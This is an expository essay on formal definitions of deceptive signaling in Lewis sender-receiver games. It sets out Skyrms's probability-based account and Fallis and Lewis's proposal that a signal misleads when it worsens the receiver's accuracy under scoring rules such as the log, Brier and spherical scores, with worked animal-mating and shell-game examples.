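# Measuring deceptive signals by the receiver's loss of accuracy

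## Signaling games, Skyrms's definition of deception and the measurement of accuracy

In philosophy and the study of animal behavior, a deceptive signal is, roughly, one that misleads its receiver to the sender's advantage. Examples include a bluff in poker and an alarm call that an animal gives when no predator is near, to scare rivals away from food. Several philosophers have tried to make this definition exact, and much of the difficulty is in defining "misleads". In his 2010 book *Signals*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms defined a misleading signal by which probabilities it raises or lowers. In *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, Don Fallis and Peter Lewis argued that this definition counts honest evidence as misleading, and proposed that a signal misleads when it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate as a whole. Both accounts use a simple model of communication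 that the philosopher David Lewis introduced in 1969.

### The sender-receiver game

David Lewis wanted to explain how conventions of language could exist without presupposing earlier conventions, as Paternotte recalls in a review of *Signals*. His game has two players, a sender and a receiver. Nature randomly picks one of several mutually exclusive states of the world. The sender sees the state and sends a signal. The receiver sees only the signal and then chooses an act. The state and the act together determine each player's payoff. The signals mean nothing at the start. Skyrms (2008), in a draft of *Signals*, points out that swapping the signals in both players' strategies leaves every payoff unchanged. What a signal comes to convey depends on how senders use it.

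In Lewis's version, the two players always receive the same payoff and each state has exactly one right act, so neither player has a reason to deceive. In the coin-toss game in *When Less is More* (2025), the players' interests are completely opposed. The sender sees how a coin has landed and either reports it truthfully or lies. She gains only if the receiver guesses wrong, and he gains only if he guesses right.

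In many interesting cases, the players' interests partly overlap. Fallis and Lewis describe one with two states. Females of an imaginary species are either terrestrial or amphibious, and a male cannot tell which. After receiving a female's signal, he chooses where to mate. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the female, who is the sender, and the second is the male's.

| | Dry land | Water | Beach |
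|---|---|---|---|
| S1: she is terrestrial | 12, 10 | 0, 0 | 12, 6 |
| S2: she is amphibious | 4, 0 | 0, 10 | 12, 6 |

Suppose the two types are equally common. Then the prior, meaning the probabilities of the states from the receiver's standpoint before any signal, is (1/2, 1/2). Suppose also that females follow this rule:

- A terrestrial female sends signal M1 with probability 3/4 and M3 with probability 1/4.
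- An amphibious female sends M1 with probability 3/8, M2 with probability 3/8 and M3 with probability 1/4.

Bayes' rule turns the sender's habits into the posterior, the probabilities after the signal. The probability of a state given a signal is the probability of the state and the signal together, divided by the total probability of the signal:

P(S1 | M1) = (3/4 × 1/2) / (3/4 × 1/2 + 3/8 × 1/2) = 2/3

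So M1 moves the probabilities from (1/2, 1/2) to (2/3, 1/3). Only amphibious females send M2, so it moves the probabilities to (0, 1). The two types send M3 equally often, so it leaves the probabilities at (1/2, 1/2).

The male's best reply to M1 is to go to dry land, where his average payoff is 2/3 × 10, or about 6.7, compared with 6 on the beach and 3.3 in the water. He goes to the water after M2 and to the beach after M3. When an amphibious female sends M1, the male responds as if she were terrestrial and gets a payoff of 0.

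A signaling system is a sender's rule paired with a receiver's rule. Lewis used the term only for equilibria, pairs in which neither player could gain by changing only his own rule. Fallis and Lewis use it for any such pair, which suits the study of deception because much deception may happen while behavior is still changing. They do assume throughout that the receiver's rule is his best reply to the sender's, so their examples don't depend on a receiver who is ill-informed or foolish. A poker player can know that his opponent bluffs, and how often, and still lose to a bluff.

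### Deception without intention or belief

On the traditional philosophical account, to deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to have a false belief. This definition misses some cases of deception, even among people. For example, a poker player with a weak hand may make a large bet that doesn't convince an opponent the hand is strong, but creates enough doubt that he folds. The bet made the opponent think a strong hand was more likely, but it didn't give him a false belief.

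Defining deception by intention is even more of a problem with animals. Certain female fireflies imitate the mating flashes of another species and eat the males that come, and it would be odd if whether this is deception depended on what the firefly intends. Biologists often do without the notion of intention. *Signal reliability and intraspecific deception* (Searcy and Nowicki, 2019) defines reliability without referring to minds. A signal is reliable if some feature of it consistently correlates with an attribute of the signaler or its surroundings, and if receivers benefit from knowing about that attribute. Skyrms, whose examples include bacteria, wanted a theory that "accommodates signaling where no plausible account of mental life is available". Skyrms and Barrett later explained why in *Propositional Content in Signals* (2019), saying that the transfer of information is what signaling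 has in common throughout the living world.

Researchers call deception in this wider sense "functional deception", and its definition needs substitutes for both halves of the traditional account. Benefit to the sender replaces intention, which in the human case distinguishes deception from signals that mislead by accident. If misleading signals benefit the sender, selection or learning will maintain them, so the receivers' errors are not accidental. The forum essay *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* likewise explains that the requirement is meant to pick out signals that some process has optimized to produce wrong predictions, rather than signals that happen to mislead on one occasion.

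"Benefit" here need not mean anything that the sender wants. A standard model of evolution, the replicator dynamics, shows how little the word demands. Let p(A) be the share of a population that uses strategy A, U(A) the average payoff to that strategy, and U the average payoff in the whole population. The share then changes at the rate

dp(A)/dt = p(A) × [U(A) − U]

so that a strategy spreads while it does better than average and shrinks while it does worse. The payoffs can be numbers of offspring. They can also include the survival of relatives, since Skyrms and his critics alike count a benefit to the sender's genes as a benefit to the sender.

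Probabilities take the place of belief, and they don't depend on what the receiver knows. The calculation for M1 used how common each type of female is and how often each type sends M1. No male needs to know either fact for them to imply that, in the long run, two thirds of the females who send M1 are terrestrial. Fallis and Lewis speak of probabilities "from the standpoint of the receiver" because the sender, who has seen the state, would put every probability at 0 or 1. A male without beliefs can still act in a way that fits the frequencies, through evolution or through trial and error. If the receiver is a person with degrees of belief, the posterior gives the degrees of belief she should arrive at if she knows the sender's habits.

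### What Skyrms proposed in 2010

According to Skyrms, a signal carries information about the state if receiving it changes the probabilities of the states. The information is misleading if the signal lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. Skyrms counts misleading information as deception if the sender sends it systematically and gains by it at the receiver's expense.

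With two states, a signal that lowers the probability of the true state must raise that of the false state by the same amount. M1 from an amphibious female lowers the probability of the true state from 1/2 to 1/3 and raises that of the false state from 1/2 to 2/3, and everyone in the debate would agree that she misleads the male. With three or more states, a signal can raise the probability of both the true state and a false state while another false state loses probability. Skyrms's definition counts every such signal as misleading, because it requires only that a signal lower the probability of the true state or raise that of a false one. Fallis and Lewis think the definition therefore wrongly includes honest evidence.

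Whether a player gains or loses from a signal depends on the baseline. Skyrms's definition does not state one, but Fallis and Lewis read him as comparing each player's payoff with what that player would have received had the receiver known the state for certain. An amphibious female who sends M1 gets 4, and the male gets 0. Had he been fully informed, he would have taken her to the water, where she would have got 0 and he would have got 10. The signal is misleading, she gains and he loses, so on Skyrms's definition she has deceived him.

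Fallis and Lewis accept that M1 misleads here but doubt that it deceives. An amphibious female could have sent M3, which gives her a payoff of 12 and misleads nobody. Her average payoff over the signals she sends is 4.5, so M1, at 4, does worse than average, and under the replicator dynamics amphibious females will send it less and less. Comparing whole strategies does not clearly show that M1 deceives either. The females' rule has an average payoff of about 8.3, which is more than the 6 they would get by always revealing their type but less than the 12 they would get by sending the same signal in every state. Whether the misleading use of M1 is more than a mistake may therefore depend on what the females did before. The objection seems fair, but Fallis and Lewis do not replace the definition of benefit they reject with a complete one. Instead, they take it as a sign that a misleading signal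 is no accident if the signal belongs to an equilibrium or the dynamics tend to make it more common.

They also drop the requirement that the receiver must lose. A white lie can deceive its hearer while sparing them embarrassment, and the receiver's loss does not explain why senders keep sending the signal. Skyrms himself thought it mattered little whether the definition included this requirement. Both sides agree that a deceptive signal is a misleading signal that the sender benefits from sending. They disagree about what makes a signal misleading and what counts as a benefit to the sender, and the first of these questions is the one that requires a measure of accuracy.

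### Scoring the receiver's probabilities

A scoring rule is a formula that gives the inaccuracy of a set of probabilities, given the true state. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect. The term comes from economics, and James Joyce, in *Accuracy and Coherence*, illustrates it with a weather forecaster whose employer docks her pay according to how far her stated chances of rain were from the actual weather. Philosophers use the same formulas differently. Joyce uses them to let a third party judge how good a set of probabilities is, rather than to give anyone an incentive. This suits signaling games well, since a third party can score the probabilities attached to a firefly's flash whether or not any firefly holds them.

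In *Accuracy, conditionalization, and probabilism*, Lewis and Fallis give the standard formulas for mutually exclusive states. Here b(i) is the probability of the true state and b(j) is the probability of any state j.

- Log score: −ln b(i)
- Brier score: (1 − b(i))² + the sum of b(j)² over all the false states
- Spherical score: 1 − b(i) / √(the sum of b(j)² over all states, the true one included)

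The log score depends only on the probability assigned to the true state, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The Brier score is the squared Euclidean distance between two points, one whose coordinates are the probabilities assigned to the states and one with 1 for the true state and 0 for the rest. It never exceeds 2. The spherical score is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the same two points as seen from the origin, and it never exceeds 1.

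If three states are equally likely for a receiver, the probabilities are (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The log score is −ln(1/3), or 1.10. The Brier score is (2/3)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)² = 6/9, or 0.67. The squared probabilities add up to 1/3, so the spherical score is 1 − (1/3)/√(1/3), or 0.42. All three scores are the same whichever state is true. The table compares them with the scores for the mating game.

| Probabilities | True state | Log | Brier | Spherical |
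|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | any | 1.10 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| (1/2, 1/2), before the signal | either | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| (2/3, 1/3), after M1 | S1 | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| (2/3, 1/3), after M1 | S2 | 1.10 | 0.89 | 0.55 |

The scores use different scales, so 0.89 on one can't be meaningfully compared with 0.55 on another, but the male's inaccuracy before and after the signal can be compared on the same score. M1 lowers his inaccuracy on every score when it comes from a terrestrial female and raises it on every score when it comes from an amphibious one. The scores would be expected to agree, because with two states every change moves both probabilities toward the truth or both away from it. Joyce's minimum requirement for any measure of accuracy is that the score must improve when probabilities move toward the truth and none move away from it.

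The first and last rows show how the scoring rules can produce different rankings. Both rows give the true state a probability of 1/3, so their log scores are equal. The last row does worse on the Brier and spherical scores because it puts all the remaining probability on one false state instead of spreading it over two.

### Strict propriety

Not every formula that rewards closeness to the truth will serve. The property that philosophers most often demand is strict propriety. Write I(i, b) for the inaccuracy of probabilities b when state i is true. A scoring rule is strictly proper if, for any probabilities b and any different probabilities c,

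the sum of b(i) × I(i, b) over all states is less than the sum of b(i) × I(i, c) over all states.

Both sums are expected inaccuracies, with the states weighted by b. In words, anyone who calculates with her own probabilities will find that they have a lower expected inaccuracy than any others she might adopt.

The absolute-value score, which lacks this property, shows why it matters. It adds up the distances between each probability and the truth (1 for the true state, 0 for the others), so lower scores are better. Suppose a receiver's probabilities are (2/3, 1/3). Her score is 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3 if the first state is true and 4/3 if the second is, so her expected score is 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 4/3, or about 0.89. If she moved to (1, 0), she would score 0 in the first state and 2 in the second, which by her current probabilities gives an expected score of 0.67. She could therefore improve her expected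 score by becoming certain without any new evidence. On the Brier score, she expects 0.44 if she keeps her probabilities and 0.67 if she moves to (1, 0), so she does better to keep them.

Joyce's example is a fair die. Someone who gives probability 5/6 to each of the six claims "face 1 will not come up", "face 2 will not come up" and so on has the probabilities she should. But under the absolute-value score she would expect to do better by being certain of all six, which cannot all be true. Lewis and Fallis call beliefs governed by such a rule "pathologically unstable", because a person could lower her expected inaccuracy by changing them without having learned anything. The log, Brier and spherical scores are all strictly proper. According to *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, arguments of this kind now most commonly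 assume strictly proper rules. Blackwell and Drucker, whom Lewis and Fallis discuss, object that requiring strict propriety forbids a person who discovers a past mistake in her reasoning to correct it unless she has new evidence.

On any strictly proper score, a signal that changes the receiver's probabilities makes him more accurate on average, as long as his posterior matches the sender's actual habits. After M1, for example, the male's probabilities are (2/3, 1/3), which are also the true frequencies of the two types among the females who send M1. His average inaccuracy on the Brier score over all those encounters is therefore 2/3 × 0.22 + 1/3 × 0.89, or about 0.44, compared with 0.50 before the signal. A signal can still mislead him badly in one of the states, so whether M1 misleads depends on the state in which the female sends it. If senders change their habits faster than receivers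 can adjust, as when a new mimic arrives, the average gain in accuracy is no longer guaranteed.

Elsewhere in *Signals*, Skyrms measures the informational distance between two sets of probabilities by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Fallis and Lewis observe that the divergence of a posterior from certainty of the truth is the log score of that posterior, which is one of these measures. If Skyrms had used it to define misleading signals, he would have said that a signal misleads exactly when it lowers the probability of the true state, and would have left out the clause about false states.

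Fallis and Lewis propose that a signal misleads if and only if it makes the receiver's posterior probabilities more inaccurate than the prior ones, with both measured against the same true state. Philosophers dispute which measure of inaccuracy is right, but the proposal requires only an acceptable one, and Fallis and Lewis do not commit to the log score or any other.

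## The shell game: a false possibility gains probability and no one is misled

The problem with Skyrms's definition is its second clause, which counts a signal as misleading whenever it raises the probability of a false state. Fallis and Lewis show this with the example of a street performer who hides a ball under one of three cups. The performer lets a passer-by pick a cup at random and turn it over. Suppose the passer-by turns over the third cup and finds it empty.

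At the start the ball is equally likely to be under each cup, so the probabilities are (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). If the ball is under cup 1 or cup 2, the third cup is certain to be empty. If the ball is under cup 3, it can't be. Bayes' rule then gives

P(cup 1 | third cup empty) = (1 × 1/3) / (1 × 1/3 + 1 × 1/3 + 0 × 1/3) = 1/2

and the same for cup 2, so the probabilities become (1/2, 1/2, 0). Say the ball is in fact under cup 1. The passer-by still doesn't know that, but he knows one place where the ball is not, which is more than he knew before. Yet the probability of cup 2, a false state, has gone up from 1/3 to 1/2. By Skyrms's second clause, the empty cup misled him.

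All three standard scores improve. Cup 1 is the true state here:

| Score | Before, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | After, (1/2, 1/2, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Log | 1.10 | 0.69 |
| Brier | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Spherical | 0.42 | 0.29 |

The figures would be the same if the ball were under cup 2. But they depend on the cups starting with equal probabilities, because with some unequal starting probabilities, ruling out a false state makes the Brier score worse.

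The same problem arises outside the shell game. Probabilities add up to 1, so when evidence rules out a false state with probability p, the total probability of the other states rises by p. If the evidence doesn't favor any of them over the others, each one's probability grows by the same factor, 1/(1 − p), which is 3/2 in the shell game. This raises the probability of every remaining false state as well as the true one. Suppose there were ten cups and the passer-by turned over nine empty ones in a row. On Skyrms's definition, each of the first eight would mislead him, but the ninth would not, because it leaves only one place for the ball.

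The second clause does capture one way that evidence can mislead a person, which is to mislead him about a narrow question while leaving him better informed about a wider one. Suppose the passer-by has bet a friend that the ball is not under cup 2, and cares about nothing else, so that for him the only states are "under cup 2" and "somewhere else". Seeing that the third cup is empty lowers the probability of the true state, "somewhere else", from 2/3 to 1/2, and every score gets worse. Skyrms's definition in effect treats each state as a separate yes-or-no question and counts a signal as misleading if it makes the receiver less accurate on any one of them. But a signaling game lists the states that matter to the players, so to decide whether a signal misled the receiver about which state is true, it seems right to judge the probabilities of all the states together.

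The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith had already objected to the second clause in a 2011 review of *Signals*, as had Fallis (2015) in *Skyrms on the Possibility of Universal Deception*.

### The same shift in a mating game

Nobody gains from an empty cup, whereas Skyrms was interested in signals that benefit their sender. But the same shift in probabilities occurs in a game he used as an example of deception. Fallis and Lewis call it Game 1 and illustrate it with a story much like the one about terrestrial and amphibious females, but with a third type. Terrestrial females can mate on dry land or on the beach, amphibious females on the beach or in the water, and aquatic females only in the water. The female's payoff comes first in each cell and the male's second.

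| | Dry land | Water | Beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1: she is terrestrial | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| S2: she is amphibious | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| S3: she is aquatic | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

An aquatic female and the male both prefer the water. The other two types of female do best on the beach, and their interests partly conflict with those of the male, who would rather take a terrestrial female to dry land and an amphibious one to the water. The three types are equally common, so a male who has received no signal does best by choosing the water, for an average payoff of 20/3, or about 6.7.

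Suppose that terrestrial and amphibious females always send M1 and aquatic females always send M2. After M2 the male is certain that the female is aquatic and goes to the water. After M1 his probabilities are (1/2, 1/2, 0). He then goes to the beach, which gives him 8 for sure, while dry land and the water each give him an average of 5. Fallis and Lewis call this pair of rules Signaling System 1.1. It is an equilibrium because every female gets 10, the highest payoff in the game, and the male can't improve on his replies.

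When an amphibious female sends M1, the signal raises the probability that she is terrestrial, which is false, from 1/3 to 1/2. She gets 10 instead of the 2 she would have got if the male had known her type, and he gets 8 instead of 10. The females do this systematically, so the signal meets all the conditions in Skyrms's definition of deception.

But M1 shifts the male's probabilities from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/2, 0), just as the empty cup did for the passer-by, and the scores improve by the same amounts. Females use M1 as if it meant "I am either terrestrial or amphibious", which is true of every female who sends it. If the empty cup does not mislead the passer-by, it is hard to see how M1 could mislead the male. Unlike the cup, the female has a motive for being vague. That motive matters for whether she benefits from the signal, but it doesn't change how the signal affects the male's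 probabilities. The male gets a payoff of 8 from her, whereas his uninformed choice of the water would have got him 10. That loss matters if one judges signals by payoffs instead of accuracy.

Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, also deny that this equilibrium involves deception. They call M1 a "strategic withholding of information". Their reasons concern the male's acts more than his probabilities. He never chooses an act that suits only one type when the female is of another type. He goes to the beach, which works reasonably well with both types that send M1.

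They also point out that signals can count as misinformation on Skyrms's definition even when there is no conflict of interest. In one of their examples there are three equally likely states but only two signals, and the sender and the receiver always get the same payoff. Their best strategy is to use one signal for two of the states and the other signal for the third. The shared signal moves the probabilities to (1/2, 1/2, 0), so whichever of the two states is actual, it raises the probability of the other from 1/3 to 1/2. The sender would be more specific if it had a third signal. Skyrms would not call this deception, since neither player gains at the other's expense, but the shared signal still counts as misinformation on his definition.

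For contrast, Shea and colleagues give a case that they do regard as deception. Males are of high or low quality and females want to mate only with the high-quality ones. In the version they work through, a quarter of the males are of high quality and always send a costly signal. Low-quality males, for whom the signal costs more, send it a third of the time. The probability that a male who sends it is of high quality is therefore

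(1 × 1/4) / (1 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 3/4) = 1/2

When a low-quality male sends the signal, the probability that he is low-quality falls from 3/4 to 1/2. The female's Brier score rises from 0.125 to 0.50, and her payoff is 0 if she mates with him and 1 if she refuses. Shea and colleagues use a theory of what signals mean to explain the difference between the two cases. The accuracy test distinguishes them in the same way without such a theory. Fallis and Lewis agree that the low-quality male deceives.

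### Evidence that misleads in both directions

Skyrms's definition has a second difficulty when one piece of evidence follows another. Fallis and Lewis suppose that S1 is true and consider three pieces of evidence. The first moves the probabilities from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5). From there, the second would return them to (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and the third would move them to (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). On Skyrms's definition, all three are misleading. The last row of the table shows the combined effect of the first and third.

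| Step, with S1 true | On Skyrms's definition | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5) | misleading, because S2 rises | −0.107 |
| (2/5, 2/5, 1/5) to (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | misleading, because S1 falls and S3 rises | +0.107 |
| (2/5, 2/5, 1/5) to (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) | misleading, because S3 rises | −0.185 |
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) | not misleading | −0.292 |

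So a move and its reversal can both be misleading. Fallis and Lewis say that "two epistemic wrongs can make an epistemic right", because two misleading steps can together raise the probability of the true state and lower that of both false states.

By Bayes' rule, the evidence behind the first step must be half as likely in S3 as in either of the other states, so it is weak evidence against S3, which is false. The evidence behind the third step must be half as likely in S2 as in the others, so it is weak evidence against S2, which is also false. Finding an empty cup would be stronger evidence of the same kind. Skyrms's verdict is right only for the second piece of evidence, because it is twice as likely in S3 as in S1 and so favors a false state over the true one.

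The Brier score puts the three steps in the right order. The receiver's score starts at 0.67, improves to (3/5)² + (2/5)² + (1/5)², or 0.56, at (2/5, 2/5, 1/5), and improves again to (1/2)² + (1/4)² + (1/4)², or 0.375, at (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). The log score also improves at each step, from 1.10 to 0.92 to 0.69, as does the spherical score, from 0.42 to 0.33 to 0.18.

No scoring rule could reproduce the oddity. Suppose I(p) is the inaccuracy of a set of probabilities p, with the true state held fixed. If the receiver moves from p to q and then from q to r, his inaccuracy changes by I(q) − I(p) and then by I(r) − I(q). These changes add up to I(r) − I(p), the change from start to finish. The changes from a move and its reversal therefore add up to zero, so the two moves cannot both make the receiver less accurate. Two steps that each make him less accurate also cannot leave him more accurate overall.

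This is a good reason to define misleading signals by a score, but it doesn't help anyone choose one. The cancellation works for any formula that assigns one number to each set of probabilities, including the absolute-value score, which is not strictly proper.

Fallis and Lewis concede that Skyrms's definition is not contradictory here, only very strange. A defender of Skyrms could reply that two pieces of evidence can each be misleading alone and still help together, but this reply doesn't cover the example with three states. Suppose that a spy ring sends either of two messages alone as a decoy and sends both to mark the real target. An eavesdropper who intercepts only one message will look in the wrong place, and with both he will look in the right one. But once he has the first message, the second no longer misleads him. In the example with three states, the third piece of evidence counts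 as misleading on Skyrms's definition even for a receiver who already has the first.

### Skyrms against Kant

In the *Groundwork*, Immanuel Kant argued that if everyone made it a rule to lie when it benefited them, the rule would defeat itself. Other philosophers had replied that universal deception involves no logical contradiction. Skyrms wanted to use games of this kind to show the stronger claim that universal deception can exist at equilibrium, where neither side has any incentive to change its behavior. System 1.1 doesn't show this, because M2 reveals the truth about aquatic females. He therefore modified the game so that every signal rules out some false states and raises the probability of others.

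Suppose there are four equally common types of female, in two pairs. For each type there is a place where the male gets 10 and she gets 2, and each pair shares a compromise place where he gets 8 and she gets 10. Everywhere else both get 0. Females of the first pair send M1 and females of the second pair send M2. After either signal the male knows the pair but not the type, so he goes to the compromise place, where he gets 8, rather than guess her type and get 5 on average. Every female gets the maximum payoff, so this is an equilibrium. Each signal raises the probability of a false type from 1/4 to 1/2, and leaves the female better off and the male worse off than if he had known her type, so every signal is deceptive on Skyrms's definition.

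By the accuracy test, none of these signals is deceptive. The probability of the true type also rises from 1/4 to 1/2, two false types drop out, and the male's Brier score improves from 0.75 to 0.50. Fallis makes this objection to Skyrms's own example. He argues that the signals merely fail to make the receiver as well informed as she could have been, and that Kant would not have regarded them as deception because they do not mislead her. Skyrms had described such signals as half-truths, and Godfrey-Smith replied that "to tell half the truth is not to tell a half-truth". In a review of Skyrms, Cedric Paternotte likewise objected that half-truths are not completely deceptive. He added that Skyrms's definition leaves out intention, which weakens the challenge to Kant even if the signals do mislead.

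The accuracy view shows more than that Skyrms's example fails. In these models, no signal can mislead in every state in which senders use it. The proof is simplest with the log score, on which a signal misleads exactly when it lowers the probability of the true state. Suppose a signal did this in every state in which senders use it. The probabilities of those states added up to at most 1 before the signal, so they would now add up to less than 1. But the signal rules out every other state, so they must add up to 1. For the other strictly proper scores, the conclusion follows because a signal that changes the probabilities makes the receiver more accurate on average, which it could not do if it made him less accurate every time.

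So a signal can mislead in some states only if it informs in others. Kant reached a similar conclusion with a very different argument. The proof assumes that the receiver's probabilities match what senders currently do. If senders had only recently started lying, they could mislead receivers in every encounter until the receivers noticed the change.

Skyrms's definition also influenced Justin Bruner's *Disclosure and Information Transfer in Signaling Games*, which concluded that deception is possible at equilibrium even with signals that individuals cannot fake. Fallis and Lewis reject his example for the same reason they reject System 1.1.

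### Whether withholding information is deceptive

Skyrms's defenders could accept all this arithmetic and still say that the amphibious female deceives the male, because she keeps him from learning her type. In 1977, the philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan used "deception" in this wider sense, which counts preventing someone from becoming better informed as deception, and several researchers have followed them. Fallis himself thinks this sense is important, and grants that in this sense Skyrms showed that universal deception is possible.

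A drawback of the wider sense is that it compares what the receiver knows after the signal with what he could have known, rather than with what he knew before. A female who sends the same signal as every other female changes no probabilities, yet she would deceive the male if she gained by his ignorance. Fallis and Lewis note that most philosophers would say she keeps him in the dark, and would reserve "deceive" for something worse. They are willing to call such behavior sneaky.

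The wider sense of deception, which includes withholding information, does not justify Skyrms's definition either, because a rise in the probability of a false state is a poor sign of withholding. Suppose a sender could reveal that S1 is true but sends a signal that only moves the probabilities from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). She withholds information, but her signal is not misleading under Skyrms's definition, because the true state becomes more probable and both false states become less probable. In the example with three states and two signals, the sender tells the receiver as much as her signals allow, yet her signal is misleading under the definition.

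Withholding information can mislead, as Fallis and Lewis accept, and the accuracy test shows when it does. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that half the used cars in a market have flood damage, and that sellers of damaged cars mention the damage four times out of five. Sellers of undamaged cars have nothing to mention. Silence is then a signal, and the probability that a car is damaged when its seller is silent is

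(1/5 × 1/2) / (1/5 × 1/2 + 1 × 1/2) = 1/6

A seller who keeps quiet about flood damage lowers the probability the buyer gives to the truth from 1/2 to 1/6, and the buyer's Brier score rises from 0.50 to 1.39. The silence misleads because most sellers with flood damage would have mentioned it. If no seller ever mentioned flood damage, silence would leave the probability at 1/2 and mislead nobody. In System 1.1, amphibious females never tell males that they are amphibious, and terrestrial females are just as vague, so M1 gives a male no more reason to think that a female is terrestrial than amphibious.

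## A mating signal that lowers the receiver's accuracy on every standard measure

Fallis and Lewis get a misleading signal out of the same game as System 1.1 by having terrestrial females send M1 more often than amphibious ones do. The payoffs stay the same: with either type the male gets 8 on the beach, and he would get 10 with a terrestrial female on dry land or an amphibious one in the water. In what they call Signaling System 1.2, females follow this rule:

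- A terrestrial female sends M1 with probability 7/9 and M2 with probability 2/9.
- An amphibious female sends M1 with probability 2/9 and M2 with probability 7/9.
- An aquatic female always sends M3.

It is as if M1 meant "I am terrestrial" and M2 meant "I am amphibious", and females of both types gave the wrong answer about 22% of the time. Each female might vary her signal, or 7/9 of the terrestrial females might always send M1 while the rest always send M2. The male's probabilities are the same either way:

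P(S2 | M1) = (2/9 × 1/3) / (7/9 × 1/3 + 2/9 × 1/3 + 0 × 1/3) = 2/9

M1 changes the probabilities from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (7/9, 2/9, 0). Dry land then gives the male an average payoff of 7/9 × 10, or about 7.8, and the water gives him about 2.2. The beach gives him 8 for certain, so he goes to the beach. M2 changes the probabilities to (2/9, 7/9, 0), and he again goes to the beach. After M3 he is certain that the female is aquatic and goes to the water.

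An amphibious female who sends M1 lowers the probability of the true state from 1/3 to 2/9. Most uses of M1 don't have this effect, because seven in nine of the females who send it are terrestrial. When an amphibious female sends M2, she raises the probability of the true state to 7/9. Fallis and Lewis therefore don't offer this system as the example of universal deception that Skyrms wanted. Males learn more here on average than in System 1.1. Their average Brier score is 0.35 after M1 or M2, compared with 0.50 after M1 in System 1.1.

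### When the true state becomes less probable

Probabilities add up to 1, so a signal that lowers the probability of the true state must raise that of at least one false state. The first clause of Skyrms's definition therefore never applies without the second, and the definition reduces to the condition that a signal misleads if it raises the probability of any false state. M1 from an amphibious female meets this condition, because it raises the probability that she is terrestrial from 1/3 to 7/9. Fallis and Lewis agree that she misleads the male, but think Skyrms's definition reaches this result for the wrong reason, since an empty cup also raises the probability of a false state.

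If there were only two states, a fall in the probability the receiver assigns to the true state would be enough to show that he had become less accurate. With three or more, the probability he assigns to a false state may also fall, which is an improvement. Here M1 lowers the male's probability that the female is aquatic from 1/3 to 0. He is now less accurate about the true state but more accurate about this false one, so we need an argument to show that he is less accurate overall.

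Evidence that makes the true state less probable can still improve some scores, as an invented example shows. Suppose S1 is true and some evidence moves the receiver's probabilities from (0.30, 0.60, 0.10) to (0.28, 0.36, 0.36). His log score worsens from 1.20 to 1.27 because S1 becomes slightly less probable. But his Brier score improves from 0.86 to 0.78 and his spherical score from 0.56 to 0.52, because he no longer puts most of his probability on one false state.

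### The proof that M1 misleads

Fallis and Lewis avoid choosing a score by comparing the male's prior and posterior with a third set of probabilities, (2/3, 1/3, 0). The female is amphibious, so the true state is S2 and the middle number in each set is the probability of that state.

1. (7/9, 2/9, 0) is less accurate than (2/3, 1/3, 0). It gives the true state a lower probability and S1, which is false, a higher one, while S3 has probability 0 in both.
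2. (2/3, 1/3, 0) is at most as accurate as (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Both give the true state a probability of 1/3 and differ only in how they divide the remaining 2/3 between the false states.
3. Therefore (7/9, 2/9, 0) is less accurate than (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and M1 misleads the male.

Step 1 follows from Joyce's minimum requirement for measures of accuracy. When the probabilities change from (2/3, 1/3, 0) to (7/9, 2/9, 0), the first two move away from the truth and the third stays at 0. Step 3 needs only transitivity. If one set of probabilities is less accurate than a second, and the second is no more accurate than a third, then the first is less accurate than the third.

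Step 2 concerns something that philosophers dispute, which is whether the division of probability among false states affects accuracy at all. If it doesn't, the two sets of probabilities are equally accurate. If it does, Fallis and Lewis think that the even division is better, because it doesn't pile probability onto one false state. The step holds on either view, and they say that every measure philosophers have proposed agrees with it. The three standard scores confirm both comparisons:

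| Probabilities, with S2 true | Log | Brier | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), before M1 | 1.10 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| (2/3, 1/3, 0), for comparison | 1.10 | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| (7/9, 2/9, 0), after M1 | 1.50 | 1.21 | 0.73 |

All three scores are worse in the last row than in the first, though they differ on how much worse.

The proof covers the measures philosophers have proposed, but strict propriety alone would not be enough for step 2. Here is a score constructed only to show this:

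b(i)^(−3/4) + 3 × (the sum of b(j)^(1/4) over all states) − 4

As before, b(i) is the probability of the true state, and a perfect score is 0. The score is strictly proper. If someone with probabilities b considers adopting probabilities c, each state contributes b(j) × c(j)^(−3/4) + 3 × c(j)^(1/4) to her expected score, apart from the constant, and this is smallest when c(j) equals b(j). The score also improves whenever probabilities move toward the truth and none move away from it. Yet the male's score goes from 5.12 before M1 to 3.97 after it, so M1 makes him more accurate by this measure. This happens because the score heavily rewards ruling out a false state, even when most of the probability ends up on another false state.

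A defender of the proof can reasonably reject such a score. It rates a male who gives a probability of 2/3 to one false state as more accurate than a male who divides the same 2/3 between two false states, and it is hard to see why the first male should count as more accurate. But this objection relies on a judgment about what accuracy is, in addition to the requirement that a person shouldn't expect other probabilities to be more accurate than their own.

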